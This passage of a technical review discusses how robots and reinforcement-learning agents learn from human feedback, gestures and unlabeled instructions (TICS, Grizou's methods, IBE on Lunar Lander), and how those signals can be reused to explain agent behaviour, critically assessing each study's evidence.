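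The experiment supports only the first half of this loop. Players timed their guidance better, but the experiment did not establish that Sophie learned faster as a result. Sophie also waited longer when it was uncertain, whereas the version without the gaze always waited the same amount of time, so part of the effect may come from the longer pauses. A tie between values also does not always mean that Sophie needs help. An experienced Sophie might look at both the flour and the eggs because they can go into the bowl in either order.

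Still, this kind of display has an important advantage over a verbal reason composed afterwards, because the program computes the gaze from the same values Sophie uses to choose its actions. The gaze is therefore a faithful, though partial, account of what Sophie is considering.

An experiment with a physical robot, Leonardo, tested how a robot's gaze and gestures affect a complete task. Participants pointed at three coloured buttons to teach Leonardo their names, then asked it to switch them all on. For half of the participants, Leonardo followed their pointing with its gaze, and shrugged or looked puzzled when it had not understood. For the others, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button, and reported its state only when asked. The analysis covered nine people in each group.

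People teaching the expressive robot finished in 105 seconds on average, compared with 176 seconds for the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds, a significant difference. However, these groups were small, and the cues may have affected which sessions had that many errors. In sessions with one error or none, the expressive robot had no advantage.

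The clearest difference was in how often people checked what Leonardo had learned. They asked the expressive robot to point to a button 1.4 times on average, and the other robot 6.9 times. If Leonardo was still looking at the red button when someone named the blue one, that person could see the problem and quickly name the red one instead. Catching these mistakes also matters for later explanations, because if Leonardo stores the wrong name for a button, it will use that name when it tells someone which button it is going to press.

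### Questions that name what is missing

A robot's gaze can show that it is choosing between a spoon and a tray, but can't easily show that it is unsure how far to stay from a laptop. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue that people will teach more efficiently if they understand what an agent doesn't know about the reward. They proposed an experiment to compare ways of explaining these gaps.

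Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested one such explanation with a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup across a table. The arm uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out the reward from a person's behaviour. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how upright the cup is and how far it is from the laptop. The probability that a person demonstrates a particular movement τ is then

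P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total value of feature i over the movement, θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently she attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability. A teacher who cares a lot about the laptop but hardly attended to it (θ = 2, β = 0.05) has a product of 0.1. So does one who attended carefully but barely cares (θ = 0.1, β = 1). Their demonstrations have the same distribution, so the robot can't work out which kind of teacher it has, however much data it gets from either.

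The robot therefore has to ask. It first looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It judges what counts as a lot by comparing the demonstrations with simulated ones that either take a feature into account or ignore it. A language model helps exclude features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then uses a template to produce a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations.

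Twelve people tried three versions of the request with a real Franka arm. In the first, the robot simply asked for more demonstrations. In the second, it first carried out the task as it currently understood it, so that people could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues scored the robot's learned reward on a normalised scale, based on how good its preferred movements were. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it simply asked and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour.

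The gain is small. Watching the robot do the task wrong, the middle condition, helped participants no more than receiving no information. They knew all four objectives (keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people), so the help came from knowing which one needed attention.

Naming the feature also helps the robot interpret the reply. After it asks about the laptop, the robot treats the new demonstrations as reliable about the laptop and less reliable about everything else, and weights them accordingly. Merker and colleagues credit their result to both the explanation and this weighting.

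The study does not test the risk of the robot asking about the wrong feature. In the trials with people, the robot always named the right feature because the researchers supplied it. The robot's own method for finding the feature worked better than random questions in simulation, but if it chose the wrong one, the teacher would focus on something she had already shown well, and the robot would discount her earlier, good demonstrations of it.

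### Corrections that include an alternative

A teacher can also explain her feedback to the robot. In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021), she can add a counterfactual to negative feedback, saying what different action or state would have made the feedback positive. If the sorting robot puts a plain cup in zone 3, the teacher could say "zone 1 would have been right" or "zone 3 would have been right if the cup had been striped".

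TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's judgements, normally gets one example from each signal. With a counterfactual it gets two, a bad one and a good one. Karalus and Lindner also penalise the neural network for representing the two examples similarly:

L = max(0, cos(E(s, a), E(s′, a′)))

E is the network's internal representation of a state and an action, and s′ and a′ are the counterfactual versions. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the penalty pushes the good example's representation away from the bad one's.

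The researchers tested this in three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking to a goal on a grid. Counterfactual actions made learning faster, mainly in the early stages, when the agent makes most of its mistakes. They still helped when feedback was less frequent, or lower in quality because some of it was random. Counterfactual states were less dependable and did not clearly beat ordinary TAMER when feedback quality was low. Agents given unrelated but correct examples learned more slowly than agents given counterfactuals, so the benefit does not come only from having more data.

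All the teachers in these tests were programs that could already do the task. A program can produce a complete alternative state automatically, but a person would need some way to describe it, and Karalus and Lindner did not measure how much effort that would take. They suggest extracting counterfactuals from speech or letting people drag objects on a screen.

The less effective kind may still be more useful for explanation. "If the cup had been striped" identifies the property that makes the difference, the concept missing from the sorting robot's value table, whereas "Zone 1 would have been right" only corrects the action. The robot can recover the missing concept only if the counterfactual changes the pattern and nothing else.

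### When the person has misunderstood the task

In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes consider a person who, unlike the teachers discussed so far, acts badly because she doesn't know part of the reward. Their framework, RARE (Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation), lets a robot working with her infer which part she doesn't know and tell her.

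Suppose a grid has a reward of 10 in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. If someone starts between them and heads left, she probably doesn't know about the 100. RARE generalises this inference by dividing the reward into n parts, each of which the person either knows or doesn't know. This gives up to 2ⁿ possible versions of the reward. For each version, the robot works out how a sensible person would act if she believed it, and then how probable the observed actions T would be. It weights version i by

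exp(P(T | i)) / Σ exp(P(T | j))

where the sum runs over all versions j. As published, this formula is very cautious. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no version can receive more than about 2.7 times the weight of another from a single observation. If the actions have a probability of 0.5 under one version and 0.01 under the only other, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities would give 0.98 and 0.02.

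Once the robot has a likely version, it simulates how the person will continue. It then repeats the simulation, adding one missing part of the reward at a time, and picks the part that would improve her result the most. Finally, it completes a sentence stating which action will lead to failure, where, and because of which part of the reward. Speaking is one of the robot's possible actions, so it interrupts only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

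Tabrez and colleagues tried RARE in a Sudoku-like game with coloured pieces, which people played together with a robot arm. When a person was about to make a move that would lead to failure, the robot either only warned them or also explained why. The researchers asked people how helpful and intelligent they found the robot, but such ratings cannot show whether it had correctly identified the misunderstanding. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) describes a similar system for a virtual kitchen, in which the robot gives an explanation when its partner departs from the best plan. In its user study, these explanations improved the efficiency and quality of the interaction.

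RARE is not a ready remedy for mistaken teachers, because it requires the robot to know the true reward from the start. Such a robot doesn't need a person to teach it the reward. It might still benefit from a person's help in finding a good policy, and in that case it could correct a teacher who was praising the wrong thing.

RARE also makes an assumption opposite to that of Merker and colleagues about why people act imperfectly. If someone carries a cup too close to a laptop, RARE infers that she doesn't know the laptop matters, whereas Merker's robot allows for the possibility that she knows but was concentrating on something else. Telling her about the laptop would be useful in the first case but might only annoy her in the second. When the robot can't tell which case it is in, asking her is safer, provided it asks about the right feature.

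### Tired, inconsistent and silent teachers

Karalus and Lindner worry that people will lose patience with a slow learner, so they try to extract more information from each signal. In Sophie's Kitchen, however, the rate of feedback rose over the first three quarters of the session, and players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average. Several told the researchers that they had given more once they realised their feedback was working, even though Sophie had shown no immediate reaction.

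Cederborg and colleagues note that in other experiments, people stopped praising an agent once it seemed to have learned the task. The two patterns are compatible, because people may put in more effort while they can see that it makes a difference and stop when it no longer does. Neither result measures fatigue directly, and Sophie's players were free to stop whenever they wanted.

It is easier to show that people give inconsistent feedback. The virtual dog's trainers did, and Sophie's players changed how they used rewards as they learned how Sophie responded. One remedy is to model the inconsistency, as COACH does, and another is to help the teacher give better input. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave more useful demonstrations once they could see which kinds would help the learner.

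The robot also has to decide whether a teacher's silence means anything. In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, people judging recorded Pac-Man games said nothing about 30% of the moves on average. Under the Advise formula with a reliability of 0.7, ignoring a silence leaves the probability that a move is right at 0.5, while reading it as approval raises the probability to 0.7 and reading it as disapproval lowers it to 0.3.

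Cederborg and colleagues tried to control what silence meant. Participants first judged two videos without instructions about silence. Half were then told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. Finally, everyone judged mirror images of the same videos, so the moves were equivalent but looked different.

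The first instruction made the feedback less useful. Agents that learned from it averaged 447 points on one board and 371 on the other, 15 and 42 points fewer than with the uninstructed feedback. The second instruction lowered the average by only 3 points on each board. The instructed judgements always came later in the session, but tiredness alone can't explain the drop, because it should have affected both groups.

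The researchers also kept the original feedback and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Agents did better when they treated silence as approval, even when the feedback came from people who had been told that silence would count as criticism.

The recorded games favour interpreting silence as approval because most of the moves in them were better than random ones. Cederborg and colleagues found that, even without any human judgement, an agent that treated every recorded move as good learned better than one that treated every move as bad. With recordings of a clumsy player, the same rule could reinforce mistakes. The result therefore doesn't establish that people generally mean silence as approval. The researchers propose testing other tasks and adapting the interpretation to each teacher, since one person may stay silent about acceptable moves and another about minor errors.

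To explain its behaviour accurately, the robot should record the teacher's silence separately from her approval, even if it treats the two alike during training. Otherwise, nearly a third of her apparent judgements in the Pac-Man log could be approvals she never gave, and the agent might later cite them as her reasons for a move.

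## Learning what a teacher's gestures mean while learning the task

Najar and colleagues point out that programming a robot in advance to treat a tap on its right hand as "use this hand" takes engineering skill and forces every teacher to use the same signals. In their alternative, the teacher picks her own gesture for each action, and the robot has to work out what these unlabelled instructions mean while it learns the task.

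Learning a task and the meaning of a teacher's gestures at the same time seems circular. The robot could work out a gesture's meaning from the right action, or the right action from the gesture's meaning, but it starts out knowing neither. Najar and colleagues avoid this problem by also giving the robot a signal it already understands, either a reward function or nods and headshakes. The robot could learn the task from that signal alone, but the gestures help it learn faster.

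Gestures help because the teacher repeats them in different states. The sorting robot's teacher makes the same gesture for "pick it up with your right hand" whether the object is large and red or small and blue. Once the robot has learned what the gesture means in a few of these states, it can use that meaning in all the others.

### The four parts of TICS

The system is called TICS (Task-Instruction-Contingency-Shaping), after its four parts.

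The task model learns the task. It stores a preference p(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and turns the preferences into a policy:

π(s, a) = exp p(s, a) / Σ exp p(s, b)

The sum runs over all available actions b. After each action, the robot calculates how much better or worse the result was than it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent adds βδ to its preference for the action it took. If the teacher reacts, the agent also applies a form of policy shaping by adding βf, where f is +1 for a nod and −1 for a headshake.

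The contingency model remembers which gesture belongs to which state. It counts how often the robot has seen gesture i in state s, written c(s, i), and converts the counts into probabilities:

Pr(i | s) = c(s, i) / Σ c(s, j)

If the robot has seen a raised hand four times in a state and a pointing hand once, it assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and treats the raised hand as the gesture for that state. The teacher doesn't have to repeat the gesture each time the robot visits the state, and one misread gesture doesn't outweigh four correct ones.

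The instruction model is the robot's dictionary. For each gesture i it stores π(i, a), the probability that the gesture means action a. When the robot acts in a state that it associates with gesture i, it changes the gesture's preference by the same amount as the state's:

Δp(i, a) = Δp(s, a)

The error δ from the task model therefore also teaches the robot what the gesture means.

The shaping component lets the more confident model choose the next action. As in Pradyot and colleagues' method, confidence is the gap between a model's top two actions:

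κ = π(best action) − π(second-best action)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the teacher has raised her right hand in six different states. In each of them, the robot picked up the object with its right hand and got one nod. Ignoring the reward, the preference for that action is now 0.1 in each state. With eight actions, this gives it a probability of 0.136 and each of the others 0.123, so κ is 0.013. All six nods count toward the gesture, so its preference for the action is 0.6, its probabilities are 0.207 and 0.113, and its κ is about 0.09. A seventh state, which the robot has never visited, has a κ of zero. If the teacher raises her right hand there, the robot will follow the dictionary, and its most likely action will be to pick up the object with its right hand.

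### How much less the robot has to learn

Without gestures, the robot has to learn a preference for every action in every state, or |S| × |A| quantities. With gestures, it needs to know which gesture belongs to each state and which action each gesture means. That makes

|S| + |I| × |A|

quantities, where |I| is the number of gestures. The physical robot's larger task had 864 states, nine actions and nine gestures. The count falls from 864 × 9 = 7,776 to 864 + 9 × 9 = 945, about an eighth. In a smaller version of the task with 72 states, it falls from 648 to 153. The saving grows with the number of states because the dictionary stays at 81 entries.

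The dictionary grows if a teacher uses several gestures for the same action, but in the large task, ten gestures per action would still bring the total to only 864 + 90 × 9 = 1,674 quantities. The saving depends on many states sharing the same right action. If each state needed a different action, no gesture would recur and the robot could not transfer anything.

The comparison assumes the teacher makes no mistakes and comments on everything. It also counts everything there is to learn in the task, so it doesn't predict training time for a robot that visits only some of the states.

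### Simulated teachers

Najar and colleagues first tested TICS with a program as the teacher, on the sorting task and on a maze in which the furthest starting position was 24 steps from the goal. The program had access to the gesture the robot had stored for the current state, and gave a gesture only if the stored one was missing or wrong. The table shows the 99th percentile of the number of steps needed to learn the task over 1,000 sessions, so it describes unusually slow sessions.

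| The robot learns from | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2,476 | about 25,000 |
| Reward and gestures | 1,298 | 3,011 |
| Feedback | 503 | 393 |
| Feedback and gestures | 103 | 39 |

In 716 of the sorting sessions with the reward alone, the robot never found the four-step solution and settled on a five-step one. Adding the reward to feedback made no difference, because feedback after every action already gave the robot all the information it needed.

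The figure of 39 steps for the maze makes the result look somewhat better than it was. A session counted as finished once the robot reached the goal in fewer than 24 steps, but the robot started each attempt at a random position, often far fewer than 24 steps from the goal. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion gives only a rough idea of progress in the maze.

Gestures also reduced the teacher's work. Across all sorting sessions, she needed to give at most 563 signals with feedback alone, and at most 159 with feedback and gestures together (106 feedback signals and 53 gestures). In the maze, the maximum fell from 568 to 227, but 181 of the 227 were gestures, because each position needed one.

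Gestures helped most when feedback had gaps. In one test, the teacher never commented on a random 10% of state-action pairs. Of the 1,000 sorting sessions, 784 failed without gestures and none failed with them. With gestures, the 99th percentile rose by only one step, to 104. A robot that learns from feedback alone may never settle on a correct action in a state where the teacher never approves it, but a gesture lets the robot use approval given in other states. Gestures helped with mistaken feedback for the same reason. When 30% of the reactions were wrong, the sorting robot needed 643 steps with gestures and 4,065 without.

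Wrong gestures are more harmful. The next table shows the results when the robot sometimes perceived a random wrong gesture but feedback stayed perfect.

| Wrong gestures | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | 39 |
| 10% | 329 | 49 |
| 30% | 568 | 253 |
| 50% | 1,011 | 1,756 |
| Feedback alone, no gestures | 503 | 393 |

Once more than about 30% of the gestures are wrong, the robot does better without them. At 30%, TICS was still faster than feedback alone in 97% of sorting sessions, but its slowest sessions were slower. Wrong gestures do so much harm because of the update rule. If the robot stores "move left" for a state where the teacher signalled "pick", it moves left and gets a headshake. The headshake correctly lowers the preference for moving left in that state, but it also weakens the correct dictionary entry for the "move left" gesture.

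These errors were random. A teacher who always pointed left when she meant right would cause no trouble, because the robot would learn her convention.

### When two actions are equally good

A robot can also misread a teacher who makes no mistakes. Suppose north and east are equally short routes to the goal from one position in the maze. The teacher prefers north and points up. The robot, learning from the reward alone, happens to find the route east, so it raises its preference for east both in that position and in its entry for pointing up. Later the teacher points up in a corridor where only north is right, and the robot tries to go east.

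In the standard maze, where many positions have two best actions, gestures could slow learning. When the robot received a reward but no feedback, it needed about 67,000 steps with gestures for only half of the positions, compared with 25,000 without gestures. When gestures covered a tenth of the positions, 219 of the 1,000 sessions never finished. Najar and colleagues repeated the test in a simplified maze with a single best action at every position. The problem disappeared, and even a few gestures helped slightly.

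Feedback also solves the problem in the standard maze. With gestures for half of the positions and a reaction to every move, the robot needed 113 steps. The teacher shakes her head when the robot goes east, so it learns her route along with her gestures, but it also gives up an equally good one. Najar and colleagues suggest that a teacher who knows about both routes could vary her gestures instead. Their system would need changes to benefit fully, because it uses only the most frequent gesture for each state.

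### Sorting objects with a Baxter robot

Najar and colleagues then taught the sorting task to a Baxter, a two-armed research robot with a screen for a face. Magnets on the table marked the three zones, a webcam photographed the object in the middle, and a Kinect depth sensor above the robot's head tracked the teacher. The teacher gave feedback by nodding or shaking their head. The sensor could distinguish 35 gestures made with one or both hands, such as pointing left or raising a closed fist, and the teacher used nine of them. The robot had the eight actions from the simulation and a ninth, taking a picture of the object.

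In the small version of the task, the robot registered only whether the object was plain or patterned. In the large version it also registered colour and size, which raised the number of states from 72 to 864. The researchers ran four sessions of each version with gestures and four without. Each session used six objects, which the robot saw twice in the small version and three times in the large one. The table gives averages.

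| | Small task, with gestures | Small task, feedback only | Large task, with gestures | Large task, feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 25 | 33 | 31 | 67 |
| Steps | 135 | 235 | 166 | 470 |
| Nods and headshakes | 135 | 235 | 165 | 466 |
| Headshakes only | 42 | 135 | 33 | 296 |
| Gestures | 29 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The robot learned the large task within 24 minutes with gestures, but had not completely learned it after an hour with feedback alone. Adding colour and size doubled the training time without gestures but lengthened it by only six minutes with them, which is consistent with the count of quantities. The gain in the large task was still much smaller than the eightfold reduction from 7,776 to 945. With only six objects to sort, the robot visited an average of 61 of the 864 states with gestures and 108 without.

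The paper's first author was the only teacher, so the experiment can't show how well a novice would do. A novice might forget which gesture she had chosen or make it differently each time. Najar and colleagues call for larger user studies.

The robot also ran a somewhat different system from the simulations. It used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, and learned the meaning of each gesture directly from the feedback given while that gesture applied. Instead of using the confidence rule, it moved the task model's values towards those of the instruction model and then acted on the task model alone. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of sharing what the robot learns through gestures, but the evidence for the confidence rule comes only from simulation. In simulations with a reward and gestures, the maze took 9,141 steps when every action came from the instruction model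 and 3,011 when the confidence rule was used, while sorting took about 1,250 to 1,300 steps either way.

### What the gesture dictionary explains

During training, Baxter's screen showed the current state, the gesture the robot associated with it, the action it performed and the feedback it had perceived. The display was meant to save the teacher effort. She didn't need to repeat a gesture if the screen already showed the right one, and she could correct a wrong one straight away.

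The same display explains how the robot interprets the teacher's signals. If it repeatedly shows a raised right hand next to "pick with right hand", the teacher can conclude that the robot has understood the gesture, and if it shows "move left" instead, she can see the misunderstanding. The display shows what the robot thinks a gesture means only indirectly, through the resulting actions, but an engineer can print the instruction model and read the probability of each meaning.

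In the simulated version, the robot uses this dictionary to choose actions, so someone could change an entry and see whether the robot behaved differently. The physical robot's version is less transparent because it copied the dictionary's values into the task model, so deleting an entry after training would not remove its influence.

The dictionary doesn't explain why an action is good. If someone asks why the robot is carrying a plain red object to zone 1, the robot can answer only that it associates this state with the teacher's gesture for that movement. Like the value table, the dictionary doesn't contain the sorting rule, but the contingency model makes the rule easier to work out. A list of all the states in which the robot associates one gesture with placing an object in zone 1 would contain only plain objects, in various colours and sizes, though a person would still have to notice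 what they have in common.

Najar and colleagues tested how fast the robot learned but not how well people understood it. They didn't ask anyone new to the system to read the screen or predict what the robot would do next. Fukuchi and colleagues proposed announcing future behaviour in the teacher's terms, but this system doesn't use its dictionary to do so.

### Inferring the task and the signals together

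TICS needs at least one signal, or a reward, that the robot already understands. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) removed this requirement, so the robot starts without knowing even which signals mean "correct" and "incorrect". Grizou's *An intriguing AI paradigm* describes an earlier demonstration in which a person taught a robot to arrange cubes by commenting aloud on its actions. The person could have used "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect just as well as "yes" and "no".

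The robot instead needs a list of tasks that the teacher might have in mind. For each task, it works out which of its past actions would have been correct, labels the teacher's signals accordingly and checks whether the labels are consistent. Grizou and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped path. The teacher wants the robot to go to the left end of the bar, but the robot's only information is that the goal is one of the two ends.

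| Robot's move | Teacher's word | Label if the goal is left | Label if the goal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the bar | Dog | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right along the bar | Cat | Incorrect | Correct |
| Up the stem | Dog | Correct | Correct |
| Down the stem | Cat | Incorrect | Incorrect |

If the goal is on the left, "dog" always means correct, but if it is on the right, "dog" means incorrect on the bar and correct on the stem. The left end fits better because "dog" then has a consistent meaning, so the robot learns the goal and the meaning of both words at the same time.

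Real signals, such as recordings of speech or brain activity, vary from one occasion to the next. The robot therefore scores each task by how well it can predict every signal from the others. In the version that Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, used, the basic score is

P(D | ξ) ≈ ∏ᵢ Σₗ p(eᵢ | l, ξ, D₋ᵢ) p(l | sᵢ, aᵢ, ξ)

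Here ξ is the candidate task, eᵢ is the signal that followed action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and l is either "correct" or "incorrect". The last factor is the probability of label l if ξ is the task. The factor before it measures how closely eᵢ resembles the other signals with the same label.

From the first two rows of the table alone, "dog" could mean correct with the goal on the left or incorrect with the goal on the right. The robot also needs to move on the stem, where both tasks give the same label. Grizou and colleagues' program plans for this by choosing actions for which predictions of the next signal differ most between the candidate tasks. Some of these actions bring the robot no closer to the goal, which may confuse a teacher.

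Iturrate and colleagues tested the method live with eight people, who watched a cursor move around a grid of 25 squares and silently judged each move. Electrodes on their heads picked up the brain's response, which differs slightly between correct moves and errors. Such a system usually needs a calibration session first to learn what each person's responses look like, but this one started without it. The system took an average of 165 moves to reach the first target and about 60 for each later one, because identifying the first target also revealed what all the earlier signals had meant.

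Over 500 moves, the participants reached 6.88 correct targets and 1.50 wrong ones on average. When the researchers simulated ordinary calibration with the same recordings, the averages were 3.97 correct and 0.10 wrong. Skipping calibration therefore saved time but led to more errors. Results varied widely, from 16 correct targets for one person to two correct and two wrong for another.

The live system chose between mirror-image interpretations by using one hint about meaning, that brain responses to errors are stronger on average. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) uses a more general hint, that random actions rarely succeed. If the sorting robot acts at random, only one action in eight is right, so the signal it sees most often probably means "wrong". The paper proves that an agent can learn from feedback of unknown meaning if random actions rarely succeed, the feedback carries information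 about success, and, given success or failure, the feedback does not depend on the situation or the action. An instruction such as pointing left breaks the last condition, because its form depends on what the teacher wants done next.

In *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, Grizou's doctoral thesis, the unknown signals can be guidance, such as "go left", as well as feedback. The main difference from TICS is what the designers have to supply. Najar and Chetouani note that Grizou's robot is given the set of possible tasks and can plan how to carry out each one. TICS needs neither, but it does need feedback or a reward that it can interpret. If a list of tasks for the sorting robot covered every way to divide eight objects between two zones, it would contain 2⁸ = 256 tasks, and the robot would have to interpret the teacher's signals separately under each one.

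In return, Grizou's robot can explain more. It can report what it takes "dog" to mean and which task it infers the teacher has in mind. "I moved left because I think you want me at the left end" gives a reason for the action, which a TICS dictionary can't do. However, if the teacher's real task isn't on the robot's list of possible tasks, the robot will at best settle on the one that fits her signals most closely and give that as its reason.

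### Gestures that a pretrained model already recognises

Robots can now also get the meaning of common gestures from models trained on large collections of images and text. *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added this ability to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot had to pick up whichever of three objects a person pointed at, wait until the person held out an open palm, and then hand over the object.

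One program drew the person's hand skeleton on the camera image, with a line extending from the pointing finger. Gemini, a vision-language model, then described the gesture in words and wrote an instruction, such as to pick up the target object and wait. The robot completed 24 of 30 handovers, while the same kind of model without these additions completed none. With the drawings but no written descriptions, it succeeded in 20% of trials, mostly because it failed to respond when the gesture changed.

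People can read the descriptions, and the robot acts on them, so they accurately record one of its inputs. But they are incomplete because they refer only to "the target object". Gemini picked the right object in just 40% of tests on plain images, so Liu and colleagues used the drawn line to indicate the object instead.

This approach suits gestures whose meanings most people share. Liu and colleagues tested only pointing and an open palm, and the robot learned its movements from 270 demonstrations rather than by trial and error. If a teacher uses a private convention, such as raising a closed fist to mean "take a picture", a pretrained model cannot interpret it unless she explains it, whereas TICS can learn its meaning from her nods.

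## Reusing the teacher's instructions to describe the agent's behaviour

Unlike TICS, Fukuchi and colleagues' Instruction-based Behavior Explanation (IBE) uses what it learns about a teacher's instructions to tell people what the agent will do. It learns which instructions went with which movements, then announces the agent's next movement using the matching instruction.

IBE was tested on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which an agent has to land a rocket gently on the moon. At each step, the agent fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. A spectator would learn little from the names of these actions, because the agent chooses a new one many times a second and the rocket may keep drifting left long after an engine has started pushing it right. Naming them also takes work. Wells and Bednarz describe an earlier system by Hayes and Shah in which programmers had to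 label the actions and states in the code by hand. IBE instead takes its labels from the teacher and applies them to longer stretches of movement.

### From movements to words

The program first looks ahead. Starting from the current state, it picks the action that the agent's policy ranks highest, predicts the next state, and repeats this n times. The result is the change of state that the agent is about to bring about:

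Δsₜ = sₜ₊ₙ − sₜ

To find a word for this change, the program selects the recorded episodes with the highest total reward and calculates Δs for each moment in them. A clustering algorithm then groups similar changes into k clusters. For each cluster, the program averages the instructions that the agent was receiving at the corresponding moments, then rescales the averages to run from −1 to 1.

The instructions in Lunar Lander can be averaged because they are numbers: −1 for "fall to the left", 0 for "fall straight down" and +1 for "fall to the right". The following invented example has four clusters of five moments each.

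| Movement in the cluster | Instructions heard | Average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to the left | Left 4 times, down once | −0.8 | −1 |
| Straight down | Left once, down 3 times, right once | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly to the right | Down 3 times, right twice | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Far to the right | Down once, right 4 times | 0.8 | 1 |

If the simulation predicts that the rocket will move slightly to the right, the program outputs 0.5. The teacher never gave such an instruction, but Fukuchi and colleagues consider these intermediate values an advantage because they show how far the rocket will move.

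The 0.5 describes a mixture of instructions, though, not a distance. It matches the distance only if the teacher says "right" less often when the rocket needs to move less. A cluster in which she said "left" half the time and "right" the other half would get a 0, just like one in which she always said "straight down". The method also needs instructions that lie on a scale. "Pick up" and "place" can't be averaged, so the sorting robot would need a different rule, such as using each cluster's most frequent instruction.

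### Why only the best episodes count

An agent doesn't always follow its teacher's instructions. If the rocket drifts right while the teacher says "left", the program could learn "left" as the word for drifting right. IBE therefore assumes that an agent with a higher reward is more likely to have followed its instructions.

Fukuchi and colleagues checked this by comparing the highest-scoring quarter of episodes with the rest. Agents followed the instructions more often in the highest-scoring quarter, and the difference was larger for the weaker of the two agents.

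However, the check favoured the assumption because the instructions came from a rule rather than a person. The rule gave −1 when the rocket was to the right of the landing pad, +1 when it was to the left and 0 otherwise. The reward also depended on the distance to the pad, so an agent that followed the rule would tend to score well. A human teacher might react late, stay silent or want the rocket to land somewhere else.

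### The Lunar Lander experiment

Fukuchi and colleagues moved the landing pad at random between the left, the centre and the right, so that spectators could not expect the rocket to land in the middle. They trained two agents. Agent A, which was still learning, landed successfully 63.3% of the time, and agent B 83.3%.

For the test with people, they recorded agent B, flattened the ground and removed the flags that marked the pad. They chose 20 episodes and cut each to its last 80 frames. Nine male students who had never played the game watched the first 20 frames of each clip and predicted where the rocket would land. Five of them also saw IBE's output as a picture, and the other four did not. The program used eight clusters and predicted n = 60 steps ahead.

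The flight also had sixty steps left when the clip stopped, and the program simulated them with the game's own physics engine. It could therefore predict the landing place almost perfectly, so the experiment mainly tested whether one of eight values could convey this to a person. Outside a game, the forecast itself would be less certain. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that forecasting an agent's actions by simulation works well with an accurate model of the world but is less robust with a poor one.

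The two groups' accuracy differed significantly in only two of the 20 episodes. In one, the rocket fell in a straight line at first and then swerved far to the right. From the start, the explanation had pointed to the right, and the students who saw it made better predictions. In the other, the rocket drifted gently left while the explanation stayed close to zero. The students who saw it expected a vertical fall and did worse than those who didn't.

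Chance alone could easily produce such a result. If the explanations had no effect and each of 20 independent tests had a 5% probability of a false alarm, the probability of two or more would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

The tests were not independent, since the same nine people took part in all of them, but the calculation roughly shows how weak the evidence is. With five people in one group and four in the other, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

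A plausible cause of the failure in the second episode is that most of the eight clusters described movements to the right. The program therefore had few values for movements to the left and used one near zero for a gentle drift. Fukuchi and colleagues concluded that the division into clusters needs more thought. They also noted that a fixed n doesn't suit human conversation, in which people describe the next second or the next minute depending on the context.

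The experiment did not measure learning speed. Fukuchi and colleagues suggested that once a program can interpret the instructions, it could check whether the agent followed them and give it extra feedback. They left this for future work, so the idea that IBE could use the same instructions to both speed up learning and improve explanations was still a proposal.

### Agents that are still learning

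An agent's policy may change while people are working with it. IBE has an advantage here because it uses the policy only in the simulation. The link between movements and words doesn't depend on which agent is moving, so a program could learn it from a beginner agent and keep using it as the agent improves.

Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017) modified IBE for this purpose in *Application of Instruction-Based Behavior Explanation to a Reinforcement Learning Agent* and tested whether explanations learned from an immature agent still worked after further training. The results indicated that they did, but the program may still mislabel a completely new skill. If the immature agent never hovers, no cluster describes hovering, and the program will describe later hovering with the word for the most similar old movement.

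The same independence could make explanations useful for teaching other machines. A machine without engines may still benefit from "go left", though not from "fire the left engine". *A Study on Application of Instruction-based Behavior Explanation for Teaching* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2017) compared IBE's output with a human trainer's abstract instructions and with instructions that named actions, as ways of teaching agents whose actions differ from the trainer's.

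### When the teacher wants something else

IBE's assumption about reward fails if the teacher and the agent have different goals. Suppose the rocket earns its reward by landing on the right-hand pad, but the teacher wants it to land on the left one and keeps saying "left". The rocket then scores highest in episodes where it flies right despite her instructions, so IBE learns that "left" means flying right.

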